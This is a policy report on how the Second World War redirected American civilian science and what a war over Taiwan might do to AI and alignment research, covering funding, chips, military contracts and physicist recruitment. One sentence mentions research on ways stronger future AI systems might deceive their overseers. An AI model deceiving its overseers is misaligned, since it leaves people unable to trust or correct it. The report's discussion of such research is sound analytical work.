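# How past wars redirected civilian science, and what this suggests for AI research in a war over Taiwan

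## The question and the state of AI research today

During the Second World War, the United States government moved thousands of civilian scientists from their own research to military problems. Physicists who had studied atomic nuclei and cosmic rays in peacetime built radar sets and then the atomic bomb. After 1945 the armed services continued to fund a large part of American university science, and from the 1960s they funded much of the early research on artificial intelligence (AI). This report uses "redirection" to mean a change in what researchers work on, caused by a government's military needs.

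The question is whether a war over Taiwan would redirect AI research as past wars redirected civilian science, and whether alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, would suffer as a result. Taiwan is a self-governing island that China claims, and a war over it could range from a blockade to a long conflict between China and the United States. In the past, the US government redirected scientists through contracts, recruitment, secrecy, priority access to scarce materials, and long-term funding. Each of these worked under particular conditions, and AI research in 2026 is in a different position from physics in 1940.

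War would not necessarily hurt alignment research. A government at war wants more capable AI soon, but it also wants AI that does what its officers intend, which is close to what alignment researchers want. Some of their work might therefore be well funded, while work of no use to the current fighting loses its staff and chips.

### Alignment and capabilities research

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute, defines it similarly but adds that systems should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight and control. Capabilities research is work on making AI systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply.

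Much AI research is both alignment and capabilities research. One of the 60 projects in the British programme, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University, studies optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers can hardly predict which of many possible solutions training will settle on. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that a researcher might foresee where training will end and steer it away from misaligned results. That is alignment research, but the same people will also use the same code to test whether a change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance, which is capabilities research.

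A wartime sponsor could redirect such a project without stopping it. The sponsor could keep the staff and the optimiser, fund the faster training, and let the work on steering lapse. An outsider would still see the same laboratory working on the same algorithm.

The overlap is even wider in post-training, which refines a model after its initial training on general data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, lists better alignment and better performance on particular tasks among the purposes of post-training. Any count of alignment researchers or their funding therefore depends on which work is classed as alignment.

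### Who does the research and who pays

Companies do nearly all frontier research. The research group Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of models notable for technical advances, historical significance or heavy citation. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, industry produced 87 and universities one; the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. The frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They share less of their work than AI researchers once did. The developers of 80 of the 95 models withheld their training code.

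The money is mostly private too, at least in the United States. Stanford HAI puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion for 2025. That is about fourteen times the federal government's AI-related contracts and grants for the twelve years from 2013 to 2024, which came to about $20.4 billion. The Chinese state plays a larger part in its country's AI industry. Private investment in China was only $12.4 billion in 2025, but according to Quartz (2026), state-backed investment funds known as guidance funds have put an estimated $184 billion into Chinese AI firms since 2000.

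Alignment research has far fewer people and far less money. About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 at organisations with a declared interest in it, according to a rough count based partly on guesses from the organisations' websites. Technical AI safety is somewhat wider than alignment and includes, for example, defences against users who trick a model into giving forbidden answers. The count misses many university researchers who publish on safety but don't belong to a safety organisation. Safety papers made up about 8 percent of those accepted at two of the largest machine-learning conferences in 2026, compared with 0.3 percent at the three largest in 2019. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, so the share is approximate.

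Private donors pay for much of the AI safety research done outside the companies. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone the foundation committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

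The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that the grant-making platform Manifund compiles from public information, includes a table of thirteen funders whose expected giving for 2026, as of 1 November, adds up to about $1.85 billion. This total is uncertain because it counts some money twice, where one fund passes grants through another, and because some entries are closer to intentions than to grants. For example, $250 million of it belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI and had not published a list of its safety-related grants by that date. The total also excludes what frontier developers spend on their own alignment teams. It is well under 1 percent of a year's private investment in American AI.

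Governments give much less. Britain's Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and has since grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI and contributions from other companies and from Canadian and Australian public bodies.

A government at war could not cut off most of this money, because governments do not provide it, but a few donors could. More than half of the expected total for 2026 comes from Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz also supplies nearly half of the latest main grant round of another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Losing researchers looks like the greater risk, though. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and a field of some hundreds of specialists would probably be hurt more by losing fifty of them to military work than by losing fifty million dollars. Other researchers may be available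 to replace them. UK AISI received over 800 applications from 42 countries for its 60 awards, but it invited only 101 applicants to submit full proposals.

### Why Taiwan matters

Taiwan matters to AI chiefly because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes virtually every leading AI chip, including those of the American designer Nvidia, whose products account for over 60 percent of the world's AI compute (the chips, and the processing they provide, used to train and run AI systems). Estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chip production depend on the definition of "advanced". *All-In on AI*, from the Stimson Center, an American think tank, gives a share of about 90 percent for the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI needs. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke in January 2026 of 97 percent of high-end chips, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan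 chip dominance biggest threat to world economy, says Bessent*. Taiwan's lead is much smaller in the OECD's *The chip landscape*, which covers all logic chips below 20 nanometres. By that measure, Taiwan had capacity for 1.55 million wafers a month in September 2025, the United States 0.84 million and China 0.39 million. The 90 percent figure is the better guide here because chipmakers build AI accelerators on the newest processes, of 3 to 5 nanometres.

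American plants are slowly reducing this dependence. In July 2026 TSMC raised its planned investment in the United States to $265 billion, for 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). In *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) thought meaningful independence from Taiwan was unlikely before 2030, partly because chips made in Arizona still had to go back to the island for packaging, the step that turns a piece of silicon into a usable part. They wrote before the latest investment, but new plants take years to build, so a war before 2030 would probably still sharply reduce the supply of new AI chips.

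### The four historical cases

All four cases are American. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), a civilian agency, ran US wartime research from 1941, when it absorbed the National Defense Research Committee, founded in 1940. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly through contracts with universities and companies. The MIT Radiation Laboratory (Rad Lab), the main US centre of radar research from 1940 to 1945, had several thousand staff at its largest.

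The Manhattan Project began as OSRD research, passed to the US Army in 1942 and built the atomic bomb by 1945, under heavy secrecy. Crash programmes are usually compared with it. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, put its peak annual cost at about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product, equivalent to some $80 billion in 2020. DARPA, the US military's research funding agency, has operated since 1958, originally as ARPA. It funded much academic AI research from the 1960s on, and its Strategic Computing Initiative spent about $100 million a year on machine intelligence between 1983 and 1993.

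These cases are not fully independent. The Rad Lab worked under a contract with the US Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), and the Manhattan Project grew out of OSRD. The war years therefore provide essentially one case, from a country that won. We also can't know what the physicists would have done in the 1940s without the war.

### What a historical comparison can establish

Studying a past case can reveal that a mechanism worked and sometimes why. To determine whether it would work again, one has to list the conditions it depended on and check whether they exist today.

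Writers on AI policy have often compared AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics object that the two technologies differ too much. A nuclear weapon is one narrow kind of device, while AI is a general-purpose technology. Inspectors can find uranium more easily than software. States controlled nuclear research almost from the start, whereas private companies lead in AI. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that authors use the comparison for several purposes that do not depend on the technologies being similar.

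Authors who write about AI borrow concepts from history. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction to rival AI projects, each of which would be open to sabotage by the other side. Authors also look to history for warnings. The Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and some authors conclude that an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead would fail too. Others value the plan simply because serious people once proposed it, which makes equally drastic ideas for AI easier to discuss.

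The reply is fair, but it addresses how authors use the comparison, not whether their lessons are right. Hatz also chose works that draw explicit lessons from the nuclear case, so the sample mostly excludes writers who examined the case and found no lessons in it.

A forecast is a more demanding use than any of these. Anyone who expects war to redirect AI researchers because it redirected physicists is relying on the two cases being similar in certain respects. The forecast depends on whether the government has something that the researchers or their employers need, whether it can compel them, and whether they can do the work in secret. It hardly depends on whether software resembles uranium. Of the differences that Hatz collects, the leading role of private companies is therefore the most relevant to this forecast.

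Levin and Maas argue that money speeds up a science only once its researchers have divided the problem into parts that many teams can work on at the same time. They suggest that the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to buy. By 1942, researchers had divided the work into parts, including enrichment, metallurgy and explosive lenses. On Levin and Maas's account, DARPA misjudged the state of machine intelligence when it funded Strategic Computing for ten years in the belief that the field had reached the same stage.

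Capabilities research now seems largely to meet the condition. Developers know that more compute and better data give stronger models, and the world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Alignment research is further from meeting it. UK AISI warns that methods that work on today's models may fail on later ones, and researchers have no agreed list of subproblems to work through. A government in a hurry would therefore get quicker results by funding capabilities, and alignment could lose ground even if no one in Washington meant to harm it.

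It is unclear how much the extra money would change. In 2020 Levin and Maas thought private funders effectively could not afford a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Five years later American private investment in AI was more than three times their $80 billion figure, although that total was spread across a whole industry, including data centres. In 1940 the government could offer a university physicist more money for equipment than he had ever had. A frontier developer in 2026 has much less need of government money, though it would need considerably more government help if chips stopped arriving from Taiwan.

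## How research contracts moved laboratories to war work

Before 1940 the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Foundations and companies funded most academic science, and many academics distrusted public money because they feared it would limit their freedom. During the war, OSRD and its predecessor, the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), found a form of contract that scientists would accept, and much of the work stayed in the contractors' laboratories.

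### From an idea to a contract

Vannevar Bush, an engineer and the president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, proposed the NDRC to President Roosevelt on 12 June 1940, and Roosevelt created it fifteen days later. It began with eight members and no other staff. At their first meeting, on 2 July, the members decided to contract out research instead of running their own laboratories, which was a radical step at the time, according to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022). Much of what historians know about the system comes from people who ran it, such as Bush and OSRD's secretary, Irvin Stewart. Gross and Sampat warn that these accounts may not be fully objective.

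To find out who could do the work, the committee first surveyed universities in the summer of 1940 about their facilities, research staff and research already under way. People at the agency called the resulting list "the Bible" and kept adding to it during the war. After Pearl Harbor they surveyed industry in a similar way, mainly to find companies that could develop a device beyond the laboratory and perhaps manufacture it later.

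A typical project started in one of the NDRC's sections, which were small groups of civilian specialists, each assigned to one military problem. The idea could come from the section itself, the armed services or an Allied government. The section turned it into a short proposal with a plan, possible contractors, and an estimate of cost and duration. It preferred laboratories that needed the fewest new people, buildings and instruments, because those could start soonest. The full committee voted on proposals every week and passed them to Bush, who made the final decision and could approve urgent requests immediately.

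Once Bush had approved a project, the agency sent the laboratory a letter of intent. Contractors almost always began work on the basis of this letter, weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. MIT's Rad Lab began research on 10 November 1940, several months before the university had a final contract. Contracts ran for short periods, such as six months, on the informal understanding that the agency would extend them if the work went well. The committee could therefore drop a disappointing project by letting its contract run out.

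Uranium research moved more slowly, because the NDRC's leaders disagreed about whether it had any military use. The first university contracts went out in the autumn of 1940. The NDRC then asked a group of physicists who were not deeply involved in fission research to review the subject. They recommended a much stronger effort but thought that useful results would probably take years. Short contracts kept the research going until the evidence improved. Even after a threefold increase, the programme cost only a few hundred thousand dollars, and Bush did not ask Roosevelt to settle its course until October 1941. By the time the Army took over in May 1943, OSRD had written more than 100 uranium contracts with nearly 50 contractors, for $19 million in all.

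In medicine, OSRD's Committee on Medical Research invited laboratories to send in proposals, and panels of specialists gave each one a letter grade before Bush decided. Medical scientists therefore proposed more of their own projects than physicists did, although their work also shifted from peacetime problems to military ones such as malaria, wounds and lack of oxygen at high altitude.

### What the contract required and what it paid

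The performance clause, which set out the work, was deliberately loose. The contractor agreed to study a given problem, carry out experiments and deliver a final report by a certain date. The clause stated the objective in general terms and left the method to the contractor, so the government was buying research rather than a specified device. Scientists gave up much of their choice of problem, but their freedom over method was probably why people who disliked bureaucratic control signed so readily. The loose terms also suited the government, since nobody in Washington knew in advance how to build a microwave radar.

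OSRD also paid overhead, the cost of running the buildings and offices that a project uses, on top of direct expenses. This was new in 1940. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) reports that the stated principle was "no gain, no loss", meaning that a university should neither profit from war work nor have to subsidise it. The payments served more to remove a financial obstacle than to reward universities for taking part. Gross and Sampat find that most participants were willing mainly because they believed in defeating a common enemy, and the leaders of OSRD's divisions were typically volunteers.

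Patent terms caused more trouble than payment terms. Under the NDRC's first patent clause, the "short form", the agency alone decided whether to patent an invention and who would own it. Several companies refused to sign. The NDRC was asking them to move their best staff from company work to government work at cost, often in fields where the companies had already spent years and large sums. A company could then lose the right to use its employees' inventions, or the government could license those inventions to a competitor.

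After long negotiations the two sides agreed on the "long form". It gave the contractor the first right to patent an invention and gave the government a permanent, royalty-free licence to use it for national defence. The NDRC had wanted a licence for all government purposes but failed to get one.

The short form remained standard in medicine, where researchers already disapproved of patenting, and in the big university laboratories for radar, rockets and submarine detection, where the government supplied much of the equipment and staff. Uranium contracts began under the long form. When it became clear that the research might produce a bomb, Roosevelt told Bush to secure ownership for the government, and all the contractors accepted the change, which in effect applied retroactively. In general, ownership went to whoever had paid for the laboratory, except when the government considered the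 weapon too important.

Pharmaceutical companies often worked with OSRD without government money. OSRD gave unfunded token contracts to companies already trying to synthesise penicillin, mainly so that they could exchange information and license each other's patents. The companies that produced natural penicillin from mould paid for their own development work. OSRD's medical committee persuaded them with early evidence that the drug worked, passed information between them, obtained waivers from antitrust scrutiny and helped them get scarce equipment. Monthly output of natural penicillin rose from 425 million units in December 1943 to nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Many companies in the malaria programme signed no contract, perhaps because they disliked the short form, and submitted their compounds in confidence.

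The drug companies are a closer precedent for a frontier AI developer than MIT is. They had their own money and expertise and a commercial interest in the result, and officials won their cooperation by giving them information, legal protection and materials.

### Spending, concentration and the preference for applied work

OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in the fiscal year 1940–41 to $39.6 million in 1941–42 and $142.5 million in 1942–43, a twenty-three-fold increase in two years. By the middle of 1946 it had passed $536 million in total, or more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars. About two-thirds of that total came after June 1943, when radar and many other projects were moving from research to engineering and production. Gross and Sampat estimate that the total was ten to a hundred times what the whole US government had been investing in research before the war.

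A few institutions received most of the contract money. MIT alone had contracts worth $106.8 million, or 23 percent of the total, and 94 percent of that paid for the Rad Lab. The California Institute of Technology had another 17 percent, nearly all for rockets. The ten largest university contractors received 61.5 percent, while the ten largest companies received 12.5 percent. The agency concentrated its contracts mainly for speed, choosing places that already had the people and facilities. Radar work was also hard to divide between sites. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia complained that the system favoured big business and elite universities, and that it turned publicly funded inventions into private property.

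This concentration made research easier to redirect, because a government that wanted most of the country's radar research needed an agreement with only one university. Frontier AI research is similarly concentrated, but in companies that built their laboratories with investors' money.

OSRD preferred applied work to basic research because it needed results quickly. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a senior OSRD official, argued that the time for basic research is before a crisis, and that in wartime scientists have to use what they already know. Bush's first condition for any project was that it would help win the war. He ranked the atomic bomb above advanced rockets because he thought the bomb was more likely to be ready in time. OSRD still funded basic research when the possible gain was very large, as with uranium, and the Rad Lab also continued some.

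Alignment research that stops a deployed military model from misreading its instructions would easily pass Bush's test today. Research on the ways much stronger future systems might deceive their overseers would pass only if officials expected such systems before the war ended, or feared them as the United States feared a German atomic bomb.

### Did the redirection last?

OSRD closed after the war, but the shift in research lasted. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) links the inventions from all 2,254 OSRD contracts, held by 461 contractors, to the full record of US patents. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the share before the war or in modern times.

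Their unit of study is the cluster, one field of technology in one county, for example communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT is. For each cluster they calculated an "OSRD rate", the share of its patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded. They then asked whether clusters with a higher rate produced more patents in each year from 1930 to 1970. In simplified form, they estimated:

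log(patents in a cluster and year) = β(year) × log(OSRD rate) + cluster effect + year effect + error

The cluster effect removes permanent differences between places and fields, and the year effect removes national trends. β then measures how strongly patenting in a given year is associated with the intensity of wartime research. β was flat before 1940, whereas it would have been rising if OSRD had simply chosen places that were already growing faster. β rose during the war, dropped briefly afterwards and then climbed for two decades. A cluster with twice the OSRD rate had 20 percent more patenting by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970, relative to prewar levels. In Middlesex County, patenting in communications rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back, and by the 1960s had reached about ten times its prewar level.

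Gross and Sampat conclude that the war gave each cluster enough people and experience to keep growing by itself. New companies started in these clusters, and others moved in from elsewhere. The increase did not come mainly from patents that cited OSRD inventions, or from OSRD's own contractors. It also did not depend on later government money, since clusters with much and with little government-funded research after the war grew by similar amounts. The whole effect, however, came from the 5 percent of counties that had patented most in the 1930s, so OSRD strengthened existing centres of invention rather than creating new ones.

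The flat line before 1940 is good evidence, but it does not rule out every other explanation. OSRD may have picked technologies that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects to meet short-run military needs and paid little attention to civilian demand. Orders for military equipment could also have stimulated private research in the same places, though their checks suggest otherwise. Clusters with little OSRD money lost ground after the war, possibly because invention moved to better-funded ones. Some of the widening gap between clusters in the estimates may therefore be a transfer rather than a national gain.

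An international comparison partly addresses this last point. Gross and Sampat's *America, Jump-started* (2020), the working paper that preceded the article, reports that by 1970 American patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded most heavily had grown over 50 percent more than foreign patenting in them. American invention as a whole had turned towards electronics and communications, a shift that lasted a quarter of a century after the contracts ended.

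The economist Alexander Field takes a much less favourable view of the war. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025), he calculates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output that factories get from a given amount of labour and capital, fell by 1.40 percent a year between 1941 and 1948, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Manufacturers switched suddenly to bombers and munitions, learned to make them efficiently, and then stopped making most of them when the war ended. Most of what they had learned was useless for other products.

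Field's calculation subtracts the growth of capital (with a weight of 0.3) and of labour (0.7) from the growth of output. An earlier version, Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), gave a decline of only 0.55 percent a year. It counted only privately owned capital, which grew by 3.90 percent a year. Adding the factories that the government built raises capital growth to 6.75 percent and lowers the result by about 0.85 points, which is the whole difference between the two estimates. Both estimates show a decline, but its size depends heavily on how one treats government war plants, many of them too specialised for peacetime production.

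The economist Robert Gordon disagrees with Field, arguing that companies remembered what they had learned about efficient production and that the war raised productivity permanently. Field replies that this account fits neither the figures for 1941 to 1948 nor the slower growth of manufacturing productivity after 1948.

Gross and Sampat's results and Field's can both be right, because Gross and Sampat measured patents and Field measured factories. A country can invent more radar while it makes consumer goods less efficiently. *The impact of the Second World War on US productivity growth* (Field, 2008) directly disputes the idea that spin-offs from military research raised productivity, on the grounds that productivity outside farming grew more slowly from 1941 to 1948 than before or after. But most of the rise in patenting that Gross and Sampat found came in the 1950s and 1960s, so a period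 that ends in 1948 is too short to test that idea.

Field's stronger argument is that the war interrupted the rapid technical progress of the 1930s, according to *Economics of the Second World War*, the introduction to a journal symposium on his book. Patent counts don't measure what the same scientists and engineers would have invented in peacetime.

### Military contracts with AI companies

On 14 July 2025 the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts to four frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract is worth up to $200 million, but a company may receive much less. The four companies compete for task orders, the individual jobs under those contracts, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025).

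Anthropic describes its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". These agreements are exempt from most federal procurement rules, and the military uses them to work with companies that would otherwise avoid government business. Like OSRD's contract, they let work begin without a detailed specification of the final product.

The 2025 awards have a different purpose from OSRD's contracts. MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon's AI office said it wanted to use the companies' technology and talent to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The companies are adapting products they already sell, whereas the Rad Lab's physicists had left their own subjects altogether. On the day of the awards, xAI announced a new division for government customers. *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* (Mathews, 2025) reported that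 xAI had also joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a list of approved suppliers from which other agencies can buy. The awards have probably changed the work of some engineers at each company, but there is little sign that they changed the companies' main research.

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, had a dispute with Anthropic over the terms for using the company's models. Like the companies that rejected the short form in 1940, Anthropic was bargaining over something it had built with private money.

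### Public and private money compared

Four American companies plan to spend far more on AI than OSRD ever spent on research. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) adds up their planned capital spending, most of it on data centres and the chips inside them.

| Public programme | Amount | Share of $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Ceilings of the four military AI awards of 2025 | $0.8 billion | 0.1% |
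| All OSRD spending, 1940–46, in 2022 dollars | about $9 billion | 1.2% |
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of the US economy, 2020 dollars | about $80 billion | 11% |

The comparison is rough because some of the $725 billion will pay for ordinary cloud computing, and OSRD spent more on people and experiments than on buildings. The American economy was also much smaller in the 1940s, so the Manhattan Project's share of it, as calculated by Levin and Maas, is a fairer guide to what a government at war could afford. Even at that rate, the government would add only about a ninth to what the four companies already intend to spend.

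Military contracts would regain their influence over AI companies if the companies' other income fell. A war over Taiwan could cause a recession, close Asian markets to American companies and frighten investors. Google could fall back on its advertising business, but Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on outside investors, and a developer that had promised years of payments for data centres would need a new customer quickly. The military would be one of the few buyers with a growing budget. With a contract of a few billion dollars, it might then determine what much of the company's staff worked on.

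Revenue might not fall, though. If chips stopped arriving from Taiwan, companies that already owned a lot of compute could charge more for it. They would then have plenty of money but too few chips to buy, so the government would gain more influence by using priority ratings to decide who received the next shipment than by offering funds.

Alignment researchers outside the companies are in a weaker position. Their funders' expected giving for 2026 is roughly a fifth of OSRD's total, and the ceiling of a single military award is higher than Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far. Much of the donors' wealth comes from technology companies, and a war would probably lower those companies' share prices. A small research group that lost its donor might then welcome a six-month government contract with a loosely worded objective, even if it had been working on something else.

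## How physicists were drawn away from their own research

OSRD's contracts paid for laboratories, but someone still had to persuade physicists to stop their own experiments, leave their universities and build military equipment. The Rad Lab, the largest of OSRD's laboratories, had about 30 physicists by mid-December 1940, a year before the United States entered the war.

### How the Rad Lab found its staff

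A radar set sends out short radio pulses and times their echoes. Short wavelengths are better because they give a narrower beam, whose width in degrees is roughly 70 times the wavelength divided by the diameter of the antenna. At a wavelength of 10 centimetres, a dish one metre across gives a beam about 7 degrees wide. At 1.5 metres, which British airborne sets then used, the same beam needs an antenna 15 metres across, too large for a night fighter to carry. Engineers in several countries understood this but could not generate enough power at short wavelengths. The best American device, the klystron, produced about one watt at 10 centimetres.

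In February 1940 two physicists at the University of Birmingham, John Randall and Harry Boot, built the cavity magnetron, which produced kilowatts at that wavelength. A British mission under the scientist Henry Tizard brought one to the United States that September. The NDRC's Microwave Committee hosted the mission. Its chairman, Alfred Loomis, was a wealthy lawyer turned physicist who ran a private laboratory at Tuxedo Park, New York. In tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories, the magnetron produced about 15 kilowatts. Within weeks the committee and its visitors had agreed to build a radar for night fighters first, then a navigation system for bombers and a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns.

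The committee wanted one central laboratory staffed by research physicists. It first considered an airfield in Washington, but the NDRC could not run a laboratory itself, so the committee looked for a host. MIT had the space and could expand quickly. Its president, Karl Compton, was a member of the NDRC but hesitated because he worried about the effect on the campus, according to the history published by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre founded later. The committee members persuaded him in October.

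Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist who had invented the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, turned down the job of director but did much of the recruiting. He recruited mainly nuclear physicists, who knew little about microwaves but were used to building equipment that produced the powerful high-frequency electric fields cyclotrons need. Lee DuBridge of the University of Rochester became director. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia University with two younger physicists from his circle, Jerrold Zacharias and Norman Ramsey, and Luis Alvarez and Edwin McMillan came from Lawrence's own laboratory.

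A conference on applied nuclear physics brought some 600 scientists to Boston in late October, and the organisers used it to recruit for the laboratory by adding seminars on microwaves and holding private meetings. At a lunch on 30 October about two dozen physicists signed secrecy agreements, and Loomis and Compton then told them what the laboratory was for. Most of the core staff had joined by the end of the conference. The name "Radiation Laboratory" disguised its work by suggesting nuclear physics, which outsiders thought too immature to affect the war.

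No American had built a microwave radar before. On 4 January 1941 a test set on the roof of an MIT building picked up echoes from the Boston skyline, and six days later the team had a version that sent and received through a single antenna, as a radar in an aircraft would have to. In March a set flying in a bomber detected surfaced submarines three miles away. Physicists from a neighbouring field had become useful in about four months. The government had needed only good experimenters who could learn radar on the job.

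Sources disagree about how large the laboratory became. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives a peak of 3,500 people in 1945. The American Institute of Physics catalogue entry *MIT Radiation Laboratory records, 1941-1991* gives almost 3,900 by late that year, and Gross and Sampat give over 4,000. The most precise count is 3,897 for August 1945. The figures may refer to different months, and some may include people others leave out, such as staff at the laboratory's British branch or engineers on loan from industry. In all, 6,215 people worked there during the war. Most of the staff were not physicists. Of the 3,897 counted in August 1945, only 1,189 were scientists and engineers, and the rest were technicians, mechanics, draftsmen, secretaries and other support staff.

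### Why physicists came and why they stayed

The first recruits came because people they respected asked them to. The NDRC filled its early posts largely from its members' acquaintances, and Lawrence did the same for the Rad Lab across the country. Each well-known recruit made the next one easier to persuade. By 1945 the lab's staff included people from 69 academic institutions, among them a few from music, anthropology and political science.

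Physicists also believed the work was urgent. France had fallen in June 1940, and German bombers were attacking London at night, when British fighters could hardly find them. After the United States entered the war, nearly every scientist had friends or relatives in uniform. James Conant of OSRD later wrote that people outdo themselves in those circumstances.

The problems were interesting too, and DuBridge let the staff work on them much as they would have at a university. Early recruits chose their own sections. A committee of division heads met weekly to set priorities and left the methods to the groups. The physicists also studied the course of the war and guessed what the services would need next, without waiting for military orders, and they often had to persuade officers that they needed it.

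Pay attracted few physicists. Those on leave from universities earned salaries based on their university pay, while colleagues from industry earned more. By 1942 the differences were so large that managers feared morale would collapse and introduced merit increases.

Gross and Sampat report that by October 1941, before Congress declared war, OSRD research had involved 78 percent of the country's top physicists and 52 percent of its top chemists, as identified in the directory *American Men of Science*. Many of those counted were probably advising or running a small contract alongside their usual work, because the small first-year budget could not have paid for most leading physicists to work full-time.

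The draft mattered more later, and mostly for younger men. Microwave radar depended on recent graduates who had learned techniques their seniors had not, and the army wanted these same people. OSRD set up a Scientific Personnel office, which dealt with contractors' employees mainly about draft deferments, official permission to postpone military service. Vannevar Bush wrote in his 1945 report to the president that the armed forces took every physically fit graduate student except those engaged in war research (*Science, the Endless Frontier*, reissued by the National Science Foundation, or NSF, 2023). A young physicist who wanted to stay in physics therefore had to work on weapons, radar or other war research.

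Deferments were never entirely secure. In the spring of 1944 the Massachusetts draft director demanded fifty men from the Rad Lab. Compton complained to the under secretary of war that morale was at "an all-time low" and that his best colleagues were worrying mostly about the draft. Bush and OSRD intervened, and the laboratory kept the men. But it lost many technicians and draftsmen to the army and trained women to replace them. By 1945 women made up 36 percent of its workforce.

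The senior physicists joined in the autumn of 1940, when few of them were at risk of being drafted, so the draft cannot explain the laboratory's fast start. It probably does explain some of the later growth, and why few younger men returned to their own research before the war ended.

### What the country gave up

Some of the research that physicists left behind is easy to identify. In the spring of 1940 McMillan and Philip Abelson discovered neptunium, the first element heavier than uranium, and McMillan began looking for the next one. He left for MIT in November. Glenn Seaborg took over the search at Berkeley and found plutonium within months. The work continued because a capable colleague was nearby and because it soon had military value. Most of the physicists who left had no such replacement, and the experiments they would have done are unknown.

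Bush thought the total loss was large. He wrote that OSRD and other agencies had put scientists onto many fairly narrow projects and diverted them from fundamental problems more than people realised. "We have been living on our fat," he told the president. He said he was not complaining, since the diversion had shortened the war.

According to Bush's report, about 150,000 more people would have earned bachelor's degrees in science and technology but for the war. For advanced degrees, which train people to do original research, he expected a shortfall of about 17,000 by 1955 across chemistry, engineering, geology, mathematics, physics, psychology and the biological sciences. Even if universities began training new high-school graduates at once, those students would not be ready for research until 1951. Bush believed that no Allied country, nor any enemy country as far as he knew, had suspended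 scientific education so completely.

These are estimates of what would have happened without the war, and Bush had a reason to make them striking because he was asking for federal money, including about $30 million a year for 24,000 undergraduate scholarships and 900 graduate fellowships. Returning veterans could study at public expense, so some of the missing degrees were only delayed.

Military service caused most of this shortfall, and work in the research laboratories caused much less. Students missed their degrees because they were in uniform, and Bush criticized the country for drawing "too heavily for nonscientific purposes" on its young scientists. He accepted that sacrifice should be shared equally but thought the government had applied that principle too widely. Exempting more young scientists would have taken few people from the military. Delo, who wrote the US Army's 1948 study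 of scientists in uniform, put them at less than 2 percent of the armed forces.

Teaching suffered because the students were in the army and many of their professors were in war laboratories. A university could rebuild a stopped experiment in a year or two, but losing a class of doctoral students meant fewer teachers and researchers for the following decade.

Bush also wanted a better way to call on scientists in a war or national emergency. Everyone who accepted one of his proposed scholarships would join a National Science Reserve, which the government could summon for scientific work. Congress never created the reserve, which would have replaced Lawrence's telephone calls with a legal obligation that students accepted years before they knew what work the government would want from them.

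### Where they went after 1945

The Rad Lab closed on 31 December 1945, and most of its staff went back to universities, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They did not necessarily return to their old subjects. Part of the Rad Lab's basic research continued at MIT, which opened a Research Laboratory of Electronics in July 1946 with military support and many of the same people. In the early 1950s MIT founded Lincoln Laboratory to work on air defence, and it took many of its first employees, and much of its way of managing projects, from the Rad Lab.

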